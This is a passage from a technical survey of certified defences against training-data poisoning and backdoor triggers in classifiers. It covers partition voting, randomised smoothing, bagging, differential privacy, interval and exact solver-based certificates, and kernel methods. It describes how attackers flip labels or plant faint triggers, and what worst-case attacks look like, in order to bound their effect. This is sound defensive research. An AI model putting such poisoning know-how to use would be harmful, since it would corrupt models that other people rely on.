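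N/n can be much too low as a ceiling when labels are noisy. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, a learner needs about 2,500 tosses to identify the more common side with 84% confidence, so with a million tosses N/n is 400. But the million tosses include about 510,000 heads, and an attacker must turn some 10,000 of them into tails to change the overall majority. Splitting the data is a poor defence here, because if 400 models with 2,500 tosses each take a vote, about 336 are right and 64 wrong, which certifies only 135 changes.

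Where the conjecture holds, DPA is as good as any defence up to a constant factor, provided that its base models learn from as little data as possible. The way to improve its certificates is then to improve the base models. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by training on altered copies of each image, a standard way to get more out of few examples. This roughly doubled DPA's certificates on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on the traffic signs, without a loss of accuracy.

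### Counting how many labels it takes to capture a model

The vote certifies so little in the coin example because the proof assumes that one false toss can change the vote of a group of 2,500. A typical group has about 1,275 heads, so an attacker would need about 25 changes. DPA's certificate is black-box, meaning it uses only the models' votes, so it has to assume that one change is enough to flip a model's vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd had already pointed out that this is often too pessimistic.

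*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption with a calculation. Its method, EnsembleCert, is a white-box certificate for label flipping. For each base model and each class, it finds how many labels in the model's partition an attacker must flip to make the model vote for that class. It then looks for the set of models that would let the attacker change the ensemble's prediction with the fewest total flips.

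Suppose nine models vote 7 to 2. An attacker must change three of the seven majority votes to win 5 to 4, so the black-box certificate covers two flips. If the three easiest votes to change require 30, 45 and 60 flips, the attacker needs 135 in total, so the true radius is 134.

With more than two classes there are many more combinations to check, because the attacker can also weaken the winner by moving its votes to a third class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that it is enough to find the least poisoning each rival class needs to overtake the current winner. This is enough because, if another class ends up in front instead, making that class win takes no more poisoning. Each search is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one picks items by weight and value, and the number of steps grows with the square of the number of models.

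The method depends on the accuracy of its figures for the individual models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues get theirs mainly from extremely wide neural networks, which have exact or nearly exact formulas. On CIFAR-10 with strong regularisation, the median radius was 219 flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000, so the smaller ensemble certified 26.5% more. Each of the 1,000 partitions has only 50 labels, so one flip is often enough to change a model's vote, and the white-box certificate is no better than the black-box one. The difference was larger on MNIST, with 356 flips for 12 partitions and 82 for 1,200.

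These comparisons hold the type of base model fixed, so they don't show that 10 partitions beat the best black-box defence. Levine and Feizi reported a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions and different base models. Their median is also stricter because it covers all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only those the model classifies correctly. The result also depends on regularisation. When regularisation was weak, a few flips could sway even a model trained on thousands of labels, and more partitions gave larger certificates, as in the original work.

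More surprisingly, a single model trained on all the data often had a higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same type of model. On CIFAR-10, some of the single model's predictions could still be certified against 1,000 label flips (2% of the labels), whereas a black-box vote among 1,000 models can't certify anything beyond 500. Splitting the data may therefore sometimes waste robustness that the base model already has. So far, this applies only to label flipping and to models for which such calculations are feasible, and the formulas are only approximate for networks of finite width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried EnsembleCert on small finite models, using a looser method to bound each one, and the resulting certificate was still clearly better than the black-box one.

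### What voting costs

The main drawback is lower accuracy. An ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10 gets more than 90% of test images right, while the best DPA ensemble in the original experiments got 70%. A defender who uses DPA accepts many more errors in exchange for protection against an attack that may never come. The loss of accuracy is much smaller if the images are trustworthy and only the labels might be poisoned, because all the models can then share good features.

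Splitting the training data reduces accuracy most for rare classes. If a training set has 40 photographs of an uncommon road sign and the learner makes 100 partitions, at most 40 models are trained on that sign. The remaining models, at least 60, can't vote for it, so the ensemble may get it wrong even without an attack. Such errors hardly change the average accuracy.

Training takes less computation than the number of models suggests, because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi trained 3,000 MNIST models in 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, about 0.27 minutes each, and the models can be trained in parallel. If a single example changes, the defender has to retrain only one model. Overlapping partitions reduce this advantage, because each example then affects several models.

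Prediction is a bigger problem, because the defender must store every model and run all of them on each input. Classifying one digit takes 3,000 networks, unless the models share most of their layers, as in the label-flipping version. EnsembleCert allows fewer models but takes longer to certify each prediction, at about 5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 50 partitions and nearly 2 minutes with 500. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly. Models that generate text rarely write the same sentence twice, so the defender needs another way to combine their outputs.

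## Adding randomness to training

Voting over fixed partitions limits how many models each poisoned example can affect. Another approach is to alter the training data at random before training, for instance by flipping some labels. The same dataset then produces a different model each time, and the learner predicts the label these models would choose most often. Changing a few training examples only slightly changes the probability of each model, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

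Suppose 80% of the possible models would block an email and 20% would pass it. If an attack can change the probability of any outcome by at most 10 percentage points, at least 70% of the models still block it. The prediction is safe against every attack that shifts probabilities by less than 30 points. Researchers first used this method, called randomised smoothing, against attackers who alter the input to a finished model. To use it against poisoning, a defender has to know how large the majority is and how far an attack of a given size could shift it.

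### Flipping labels at random

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues applied this idea to label flipping in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. With two classes, their method flips each training label with probability q and trains a classifier on the result. It predicts the label that such a classifier is most likely to output, taken over all possible flips.

Relative entropy can measure how far an attack shifts the outcome, because it grows as two distributions become easier to tell apart. Suppose the attacker changes one label from 0 to 1. After the random flips, that label is 1 with probability q in the original data and 1 − q in the poisoned data. The relative entropy between the two is (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q). The learner flips labels independently, so the relative entropies add, and changing k labels gives k times this amount.

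Training a classifier on the noisy labels can't make the two cases easier to tell apart. If the winning label has probability p, an attack that brings it down to one half must produce a relative entropy of at least −½ log(4p(1 − p)). The prediction is therefore safe as long as

k ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)).

A majority of 90% certifies six flips at q = 0.4 but none at q = 0.1, because weaker noise hides the attacker's changes less well. Weaker noise also leaves the classifiers more accurate, so majorities are usually much larger. But to certify 100 flips at q = 0.1, the losing label must have a probability below about 10⁻¹⁵³, which is too small for any defender to establish by training sample classifiers and counting their votes.

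Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using least squares on fixed features. The prediction for a new input is then a weighted sum of the training labels, α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + ..., and the learner chooses label 1 if this sum is at least one half. The weights depend only on the inputs, so the learner computes them once for all possible label flips. With randomly flipped labels, the prediction is a weighted sum of independent coin tosses. The Chernoff inequality limits the probability that such a sum lands on the wrong side of one half. Finding the best limit means minimising over a single number, which takes about as long as an ordinary prediction. The resulting certificate holds with certainty, not just with high confidence. A slower combinatorial calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same majority.

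The method worked well on Dogfish, which has 1,800 training images. Without a defence, an attacker could change more than 99% of test predictions, using at most 23 label flips for each. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of test images. It used q = 0.0001, so over 80% of its noisy training sets contain no flipped labels, and the certificates depend on the tiny probabilities of the others.

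Flipping labels lowers accuracy somewhat. On handwritten 1s and 7s, the smoothed classifier was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. On film reviews, raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered accuracy only from 79.11% to 78.96%, but it also shrank the majorities, so the smaller q gave better certificates. The defender also needs features that the attacker hasn't influenced, for example from a network trained on other data.

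### Training on random subsamples

A learner can also leave the examples unchanged and choose at random which ones to train on. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) analyses bagging, a much older method that trains each model on a random subsample and combines the models' predictions by vote. If only a few examples are poisoned, most subsamples contain none of them.

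Suppose a training set has 1,000 emails, an attacker replaces 20, and each model trains on 10 emails drawn at random, with repeats allowed. The probability that a model's sample contains no poisoned emails is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. In the worst case, every model trained on a poisoned email switches its vote from "block" to "pass", so the attack shifts the vote by at most 18.3 points. If 80% of the models originally voted "block", a majority still would after the attack.

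In general, with n training examples and subsamples of size m, a prediction is safe against k replacements if

1 − (1 − k/n)^m < half the gap between the two leading labels' probabilities.

For a gap of 60 points, this certifies 35 replacements. The corresponding formulas certify 48 additions if the attacker can only add emails and 87 deletions if he can only delete them. Deletion does the least harm because it adds no false data. Jia and colleagues prove that nobody can certify more without assumptions about how the individual models learn. The result holds for any learning algorithm, including one that is itself random, whereas the certificate for fixed partitions requires repeatable training.

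There are 10³⁰ ways to draw ten emails from 1,000, so the learner can't train a model on each draw. Instead, it trains perhaps 1,000 models and estimates the probabilities from their votes. If 800 of them block the email, the share across all possible draws could be lower than 80%, so the certificate uses a lower limit, which is about 75% for 99.9% confidence. This reduces the certified radius from 35 to below 30. Jia and colleagues set their limits so that, with probability 99.9%, every certificate they issue for the test set is valid. When the votes are too close, the learner abstains.

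With 1,000 models trained on 100 images each, bagging achieved a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST against 100 arbitrary changes, or 0.17% of the training set. Training each model on more images makes it more accurate, but its subsample is also more likely to include a poisoned image. In the email example, increasing the subsample size from 10 to 100 would reduce the radius from 35 to 3 if the majority stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, using features from a network trained on other images improved the certificates considerably because each model could learn more from its small subsample. However, Jia and colleagues had to assume that nobody had poisoned that network.

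### Differential privacy as a defence

Differential privacy was designed to protect the people whose records a learner uses, but it also limits what a poisoner can do. A randomised learner has this property, with parameter ε_DP, if for any two training sets that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(the model is in S, trained on one set) ≤ e^ε_DP × P(the model is in S, trained on the other).

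At ε_DP = 0.1, changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%, for example from 1% to 1.105%. Learners usually achieve this limit by adding noise to the loss function, to the gradients or to the finished model.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned differential privacy into a defence against poisoning. Changing one training record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε_DP, so changing k records multiplies it by at most e^(k·ε_DP), a property known as group privacy. If a filter trained on clean data lets a certain spam email through with probability 1%, then at ε_DP = 0.1 an attacker who changes ten records can raise this to at most 2.7%, and one who changes 20 can raise it to at most 7.4%. With 46 records the limit is 99%, which is almost no protection.

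To certify a majority prediction, the defender applies the bound to both leading labels. Suppose ε_DP = 0.1 and the labels have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. After k changes the first is still at least 0.9e^(−0.1k), and the second is at most 0.1e^(0.1k). The order can't change while

0.9e^(−0.1k) > 0.1e^(0.1k), or k < ln 9 / 0.2 = 10.99.

This certifies the prediction against ten replaced records. The rule is valid but not tight, because it allows the first label to lose more probability than the second gains. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the second label has to reach one half to win. That takes at least 17 replaced records, so the prediction is safe against 16.

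The group privacy bound is exact, but for a neural network the defender has to estimate probabilities such as 0.9 and 0.1 by training many private models, so certificates for individual predictions again hold only with high confidence. Ma and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by bounding the attacker's expected success against a single trained model. They assume the attacker knows the algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the noise actually drawn.

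Private training of neural networks usually satisfies only a weaker condition, (ε_DP, δ)-differential privacy, which lets each probability exceed the limit by a small amount δ. The original definition guarantees that an attacker can never make an outcome impossible if it was possible on clean data, but the weaker condition doesn't guarantee this once the attacker changes enough records.

When Ma and colleagues attacked private learners, the attacks worked if enough examples were altered, but they did less damage than the bound permits. Either the learners are safer than the theory shows or better attacks exist. The bound is certainly loose as a certificate. Jia and colleagues compared it with bagging on handwritten 1s and 7s, using ε_DP = 0.3. Against 50 poisoned examples, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95%, while the private learner's was zero. At that setting, the bound allows 50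 changes to multiply a probability by up to e¹⁵, which is over three million.

Part of the looseness comes from describing a learner by one value of ε_DP. The same learner satisfies the weaker condition for many pairs of ε_DP and δ, and the curve through the best pairs is its privacy profile. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates from the whole curve. In the example above, its theorem gives a certificate for 16 changes instead of ten. DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, limits the length of each example's gradient and adds noise to the total. The paper also proves tight certificates for DP-SGD by treating added and removed examples separately.

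Stronger privacy doesn't always increase the radius, because the extra noise makes the models less accurate. If halving ε_DP to 0.05 reduced the majority from 90% to 70%, the simple rule would certify eight changes instead of ten. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) reports this pattern in experiments where many users train a model together. Stronger privacy always improved the bound on the attacker's expected success, but certified predictions were best at an intermediate level of privacy.

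### Noise against backdoor triggers

A backdoor attacker often makes only small changes to the training images, such as adding a faint pattern, and random noise can mask these changes. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) makes many copies of the training set, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input, trains a model on each copy and combines their predictions by vote.

Their certificate holds as long as the combined size of all the attacker's changes stays below a limit. If the attacker alters r images by distances c₁, ..., c_r, the combined size is √(c₁² + ... + c_r²). With two classes, a 90% majority is safe if this is below 1.28σ, since 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations. At σ = 0.5 the limit is 0.64, so the prediction is safe against a trigger of size 0.1 on up to 41 images, or one of size 0.2 on up to ten.

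The certificate guarantees that a test input carrying the trigger gets the same label as it would from models trained without the pattern. But in Weber and colleagues' definition, the comparison dataset keeps any labels the attacker changed, so the certificate doesn't cover harm from false labels alone. The certificate also has to be estimated by training many networks, except for nearest-neighbour classifiers, where Weber and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the vote exactly. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) tried a similar approach and concluded that existing methods of adding noise had limited effectiveness.

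The noise has to grow with the number of poisoned images. If the attacker puts a trigger of the same size on 100 times as many images, σ must be ten times larger to give the same protection. With that much noise, the models can hardly learn anything. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) deals with this by drawing a random subsample first and adding noise only to the examples in it. Each subsample contains few poisoned examples, so the method needs much less noise.

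Their attacker has four separate limits: how many training examples he can alter, and how far he can change each training input, each label and the test input. He can't insert or delete examples. The learner can add noise to inputs, labels and the test input, in whatever combination suits the threat.

To calculate a certificate for any such combination, Rose and Oprea use f-divergences. These are measures of the difference between two distributions, each of which averages some convex function of the ratio between their probabilities. Relative entropy is one, and so is the largest change in the probability of any outcome, the measure used at the start of this section. There are far too many possible subsamples to compare one by one. Their theorem shows that the learner can group them by the number s of poisoned examples they contain, bound the divergence within each group, and take the average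 of these bounds weighted by how common each group is. If the attacker can move each training input by at most c and the learner adds bell-curve noise, the largest change in any probability is at most

Σ P(s) × [2Φ(c√s / 2σ) − 1],

where P(s) is the probability that a subsample contains s poisoned examples and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations.

In the earlier example, the learner draws 10 emails from 1,000, of which 20 are poisoned. A subsample contains exactly one poisoned email 16.7% of the time. If c = σ, that email can change the probabilities by at most 38 percentage points, compared with 100 in the analysis of plain bagging. Across all the groups, the total shift is at most 7.2 points, compared with 18.3 without noise. If the vote stayed at 80% to 20%, the certified radius would rise from 35 to about 100 poisoned emails. In practice the noise also reduces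 the majority, so the gain is smaller.

A trigger on the test input makes the problem harder, because every model receives it. In the formula, c²s becomes c²s plus the square of the test trigger's size. If the test trigger also has size σ, it can shift the vote by 38 points even when no training example is poisoned, so the learner needs more noise. But the guarantee is stronger than *RAB*'s, because the prediction must be the same as for the clean input and a clean training set. The 2026 work on privacy profiles also gives this kind of guarantee, for private training or partition voting combined with noise on the test input.

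Rose and Oprea tested their method on handwritten 1s and 7s, with changes of size at most 1 to both training and test images. Its certified accuracy stayed above 45% with 2% of the training images poisoned, while *RAB*'s collapsed once more than 0.5% were poisoned. The method needed 10,000 models for the digit tasks and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Its certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

These guarantees apply only to very faint triggers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, and a change of size 2 could do the same to four pixels. On MNIST, when changes were limited to size 2, adding noise certified hardly more than plain bagging, which puts no limit on the size of the changes. Weber and colleagues mention earlier backdoors that used patterns of one or four pixels, so some real triggers are near or beyond the largest size at which noise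 helps.

Noise on the inputs lowered accuracy in every case, and plain bagging was always better when there was no attack. Random label flips did more harm, because each example has many pixels but only one label. Flipping labels improved on plain bagging only for tasks with two classes. For the 1s and 7s, heavy noise on both images and labels gave certificates against attacks on up to 3.5% of the training set. Rose and Oprea say they don't yet understand well how to balance subsampling against noise.

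### Robust estimators and private estimators

Dwork and Lei observed in 2009 that robust and private estimators both depend little on any small group of records. But they tolerate very different amounts of corruption. By group privacy, a private learner resists around 1/ε_DP changed records, which is ten at ε_DP = 0.1, whether the training set has a thousand records or a million. The filter algorithm for estimating means can tolerate corruption in a fixed fraction of the records, such as 5%, for a dataset of any size.

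A private learner can match this only if it almost never fails on clean data. Changing 1% of a million records at ε_DP = 0.1 can multiply the probability of failure by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the probability on clean data must be below e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Georgiev and Hopkins showed in 2022 that private algorithms with failure probabilities this small are robust to a constant fraction of corruption, and used this as evidence that some private estimation problems are computationally hard.

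Robustness doesn't automatically give privacy either. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. The first is that privacy has to hold for every dataset, while robustness proofs assume well-behaved clean data and can ignore datasets that are too unlikely. In one such dataset, five readings are 0 and four are 1,000, so changing a single 0 to 1,000 moves the median from 0 to 1,000. The second reason is that privacy must limit the influence of ordinary records as well as outliers.

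The median is far less sensitive on bell-curve data. With 10,000 readings of variance 1, one changed reading could move the median by around 0.01 under the usual accuracy guarantee, but Iverson and colleagues prove that the shift is typically only around 0.0001.

There is nonetheless a general way to make any robust estimator private. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, give each possible answer a score, which is the number of records one would have to change for the robust estimator to output that answer. They then choose an answer at random, with probability proportional to

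exp(−ε_DP × score / 2).

Chornomaz and colleagues chose classifiers by a rule of the same form, with training error as the score. Changing one record changes every score by at most 1, so it changes the probability of choosing any given classifier by a factor of at most e^ε_DP, as differential privacy requires.

The nine readings 6, 7, ..., 14 have a median of 10. Moving the median to 11 requires changing one reading, moving it to 12 requires changing two, and moving it outside the range of the data requires changing five. If the allowed answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 20 and ε_DP = 1, the chosen answer is within 3 of the median about 73% of the time. If the allowed answers run from 0 to 1,000, so many lie farther from the median that together they have 96% of the probability. With more readings, reaching a distant answer requires many more changes, and this problem disappears.

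Asi and colleagues prove that the private estimator is as accurate as the robust one, up to a constant factor, if the robust one tolerates a corrupted fraction of about d log R / (n·ε_DP), where d is the number of quantities to estimate, R is the range of allowed answers and n is the number of records. For ten quantities, a range of 1,000, a million records and ε_DP = 1, the fraction is about 0.007%, far less than good robust estimators can handle. Earlier general methods lost a further factor of about 1/ε_DP in accuracy.

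For a single quantity, no private estimator can do much better. A private estimator is robust to about 1/ε_DP changed records, so its error can't be lower than the lowest error possible with that many records corrupted. The lowest error for private estimation therefore matches the lowest error for robust estimation with a fraction 1/(n·ε_DP) of the data corrupted, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With d quantities, the two errors may differ by a factor of about d.

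The conversion preserves accuracy but not speed, because computing a score can mean searching through all possible corruptions of the dataset. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022) independently discovered the same conversion in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* and made it efficient in some important cases. They obtained the first polynomial-time private estimators for the mean and covariance of high-dimensional bell-curve data with a nearly optimal balance of sample size, accuracy and privacy. These estimators also tolerate a nearly optimal fraction of corrupted data, so one algorithm can protect both the privacy of the people in the dataset and the accuracy of the result. According to *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026), the conversion also works for estimating a property of the clean sample itself, such as its average, rather than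 a property of the distribution it came from.

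## Computing every possible outcome of training

A defender can compute a set that contains every model a training procedure could produce from any dataset within the attacker's budget. If all the models in the set give an input the same label, no attack within that budget can change that prediction. Unlike voting and added noise, this method doesn't change how the learner trains.

Training on each possible dataset is rarely feasible. With only 100 training examples and two classes, there are about 79 million ways to flip at most five labels. Most methods therefore handle many datasets at once and compute a set of models that includes every model an attack could produce, plus some that no attack could. The resulting certificates are sound because the set omits no model an attack could produce. They aren't exact, because one of the extra models may give a different label even when no attack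 can change the prediction.

Computing the set of possible training outcomes only measures how robust a learner is. It becomes a defence when the defender uses the result to choose a learner, or to decide how tightly to clip gradients and how long to train.

### Counting the neighbours' votes

A nearest-neighbour classifier trains only by storing its examples. To label a new email, it might find the 11 most similar training emails and take a majority vote. Suppose nine of them are labelled spam and two legitimate. Each flipped label moves one vote, so spam still wins by 6 to 5 after three flips. A fourth flip changes the prediction, so the certified radius is exactly three flips.

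An attacker who can insert emails could add copies of the new email labelled as legitimate. Each copy pushes the most distant of the 11 neighbours out of the vote. If the two legitimate emails are the most distant, the first two copies only replace them and the attacker needs four more to win a majority, so the prediction is safe against five insertions.

In a related method, every training email within a fixed distance gets a vote. An inserted email doesn't displace another, so it changes the lead by only one vote. A majority of 60 to 20 is therefore safe against 39 insertions or 19 flips.

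In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out that both methods already take a majority vote, which other defences get by training many models. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two methods gave better certificates than the leading certified defences of the time.

The count is harder if the learner also uses the training data to decide how many neighbours should vote, because poison can change that number too. Earlier methods for nearest neighbours could certify some predictions as robust but could not determine whether the rest were robust. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, use a fast overestimate to narrow the search for a successful attack, then test actual training sets to look for one. For most test inputs, they could either prove that the prediction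 was safe or find an attack that changed it.

### Following every question a decision tree might ask

A decision tree classifies inputs by a series of questions. The learner picks each question by how well it separates the labels in the training data, so poisoned examples can change one question and all those that follow. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) shows how to track every question the learner might pick.

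Suppose an attacker may have inserted up to 10 of 100 training emails. The clean training set is what remains after removing at most 10 of them. A very simple learner classifies emails with a single question, chosen to leave the fewest mistakes. "At least 4 links?" leaves 3 mistakes, "Any attachment?" leaves 12 and "Sent at night?" leaves 30. Without the poison, the last question would still leave at least 20 mistakes, more than the first question's 3, so the learner wouldn't choose it. The learner could choose either of the others, so the proof has to cover both.

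The new email has 7 links and an attachment. Among the training emails with at least 4 links, 45 are spam and 2 are legitimate. Among the training emails with an attachment, 38 are spam and 4 are legitimate. Removing any 10 emails leaves spam in the majority in both groups, so the filter blocks the new email whether it checks for links or for an attachment.

This reasoning is sound but not exact. It considers the choice of question and the count of labels separately, although the same 10 emails would have to account for both, so it can overestimate their effect. These overestimates can add up in a larger tree, but the proof only has to cover the questions that the new input would reach.

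Drews and his co-authors used the program Antidote to show that a decision tree trained on handwritten 1s and 7s would always classify one image as a 7, even with 192 poisoned examples. The proof took 90 seconds and covered about 10⁴³² datasets, roughly the number of ways to leave out 192 of the 13,007 training images. This single illustrative example doesn't show how well the method does on average.

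### Intervals around the parameters

Neural networks learn in many small steps, and poison in one step affects all the later ones. *Abstract Gradient Training* replaces each parameter with an interval that contains every value an attack could give it. Each interval starts as a single number. Each training step then has four parts.

1. For every example in the batch, find the range of outputs the network could give.
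2. From these, find the range of each example's gradient.
3. Find the range of the average gradient, allowing for k poisoned examples.
4. Move both ends of each parameter's interval accordingly.

If the attacker can substitute any example, its gradient could be arbitrarily large. The learner therefore clips every gradient, replacing any component outside the range from −κ to κ with the nearer endpoint. The lowest possible average gradient in a batch of b examples is then the sum of the b − k smallest lower limits, minus kκ, all divided by b. The same method gives the highest. Clipping isn't necessary if the attacker can only delete examples or alter them slightly.

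This example again fits a line through the origin, with slope θ and loss ½(θx − y)². Each batch contains the same ten examples, all with x = 1 and y = 2, and the attacker can replace one of them. The learner clips gradients at κ = 3 and subtracts half the average gradient from the slope at each step. At a slope of 0, each clean gradient is −2. The nine clean gradients sum to −18, and the poisoned gradient is between −3 and 3, so the average is between −2.1 and −1.5. After one step, the slope is between 0.75 and 1.05, compared with 1 without an attack.

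In the second step, the slope is no longer known exactly, so the clean gradients range from −1.25 to −0.95. The average gradient is between about −1.43 and −0.56, which gives a new slope interval from 1.03 to 1.76. This is wider than the range an attacker could cause, 1.16 to 1.63, because the interval calculation pairs slopes with gradients that belong to other slopes. For example, a slope of 0.75 has a gradient of −1.25, but the calculation pairs it with −0.95, the gradient for a slope of 1.05. The error carries over into the next step and grows.

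| Training steps | Computed interval for the slope | Slopes an attacker could cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 to 1.05 | 0.75 to 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.03 to 1.76 | 1.16 to 1.63 |
| 5 | 0.10 to 3.70 | 1.58 to 2.22 |
| 6 | −0.82 to 4.71 | 1.62 to 2.27 |
| 10 | −6.69 to 10.63 | 1.66 to 2.33 |

The interval proves that the slope is positive after five steps but not after six, even though no attack can bring the slope below 1.6. A defender who needs this guarantee could stop training after five steps. Clipping at 2 instead of 3 would allow one more step, but tighter clipping can slow learning from clean examples with large gradients.

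With many parameters, the intervals also widen because the method picks the most harmful examples separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to poison the same examples for all of them. They widen further because the method lets the attacker use his whole budget in every batch. *Abstract Gradient Training* reports that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data, and that the bounds are especially loose when there are more than two classes.

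The proof also assumes fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of examples, so it doesn't apply if inserting an example shifts later examples into different batches.

### What the intervals can certify

Computing the intervals usually less than doubles training time. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, *Abstract Gradient Training* reports producing certificates in a few seconds, after reducing each image to 32 features, compared with about 20 hours for a voting ensemble of 3,000 models. However, the ensemble certified more predictions at every number of flips.

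The method did better when most of the network was already trained on trusted data. One test began with a network that could tell normal retinal scans from two kinds of abnormal ones. The learner then retrained only the network's last layer, on batches of 6,000 scans. Half of each batch consisted of possibly poisoned scans showing a third, rarer abnormality. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy as long as fewer than about 600 of these 3,000 scans could have false labels, so retraining within that limit was provably better than leaving the network alone, at least on the test data.

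The same network had little protection against backdoors. Even with clean training data, changing each pixel of the test images by 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50%.

For a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicted household electricity use, the bounds on the error remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in a batch. Wider and deeper networks had weaker guarantees, and a higher learning rate made the bounds loosen faster.

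### Solving a whole training run exactly

Optimisation software can track the connections between parameters that intervals ignore, but it takes much longer. *Abstract Gradient Training* compares several methods on 128 points in a plane. The model has ten parameters and trains for 14 steps, and the attacker can flip one label. Total width is the sum of the widths of the ten final intervals.

| Method | Total width | Time |
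|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation of all 14 steps together | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact description, solved one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact description of all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

There were only 128 possible flips, so the model could be retrained on every one. For each parameter, some flip reached each end of the interval in the last row, so those intervals couldn't be any narrower. A few safe predictions still had no certificate, because the intervals allow combinations of parameter values that no single flip produces.

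Sosnin and colleagues close this gap by putting the attack, the whole training run and the final predictions into one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem that combines ordinary numbers with yes-or-no choices. These choices include which examples the attacker changes, which neurons are active at each step and how the final model labels each test input. Constraints make every gradient and parameter update follow the training algorithm, and the solver looks for the attack that causes the most test errors.

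The solver computes a lower and an upper bound on the number of errors the worst attack can cause. Each complete solution it finds is a real attack, which gives a lower bound, and simplified versions of the problem give an upper bound. Suppose there are 40 test points, the best attack found so far causes 6 errors, and the solver has proved that no attack causes more than 9. The model then gets at least 31 points right under any attack. If the solver continues until both bounds are 7, the answer is exact. The upper bound is a sound certificate even if the solver runs out of time first.

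Sosnin and colleagues tested this on models with a single linear layer, trained on 80 to 320 examples, with a limit of one hour per problem. On a dataset of 100 examples, the solver could prove which attack was worst only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. The faster, incomplete methods gave a certified accuracy of zero in every experiment, because each poisoned example was a large share of such small datasets.

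Several additions made the solver faster. One found strong attacks early by repeatedly retraining the model on slightly different poisoned datasets, many at a time on a graphics processor. Others tightened the upper limit. The solutions also show what the best attacks look like. In a model that predicted diabetes progression, the worst way to alter 50 of the 320 training labels made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

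### Very wide networks as weighted votes

Exact certificates are much easier to compute for learners whose predictions follow a simple formula. With suitable training, a network behaves more and more like a kernel machine as its layers get wider. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, where the weight of each label depends on how similar its input is to the new one. The network's architecture determines the measure of similarity, called the neural tangent kernel.

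If the network trains with the hinge loss, the corresponding kernel machine is a support vector machine. Its weights also depend on the labels, so flipping one label can change the weight of every other training example. LabelCert, a method that Sabanayagam and others published in 2025, expresses the conditions on these weights as a mixed-integer program. It gave the first exact poisoning certificates for neural networks in the infinite-width limit, but only for training sets of a few hundred examples. Gosch and others used a similar approach against clean-label attacks the same year.

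Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a way to avoid the program when regularisation is strong. Their method, ScaLabelCert, uses a support vector machine in which no example's weight αᵢ can exceed a small number C. Training minimises an objective whose slope with respect to αᵢ is

yᵢ × Σⱼ yⱼαⱼQᵢⱼ − 1,

where the labels y are +1 or −1 and Qᵢⱼ is the similarity between examples i and j. No weight exceeds C, so the first term is at most C × Σⱼ|Qᵢⱼ|. If C is small enough to keep this at or below 1 for every example, the slope is never positive. Raising a weight then never increases the objective, and every weight ends up at C whatever the labels are.

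The prediction is now a vote in which each training example's influence depends only on its similarity to the new input. Suppose six training emails contribute 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −2 towards "spam", for a total of 9. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping one of the 3s reduces the total to 3, and flipping both reduces it to −3. Two flips can therefore change the prediction but one cannot, so the certified radius is exactly one. An attacker does best by flipping the labels with the largest contributions first, so finding the radius takes little more than sorting the contributions.

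With more than two classes, the method compares the winner with each rival class in turn, as EnsembleCert does for votes between models.

ScaLabelCert was the first exact method of this kind to work on standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared it with the gradient intervals on CIFAR-10, using the same image features and similar but not identical models. ScaLabelCert certified far more predictions at every clipping level they tried.

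The method also works for networks trained with squared loss, but it then needs the similarity between every pair of training images. CIFAR-10 has 2.5 billion such pairs, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested a single model of this type only on handwritten 1s and 7s. Its certified accuracy was still nearly 80% at the number of flips where the certified accuracy of the best ensemble of such models had fallen to zero.

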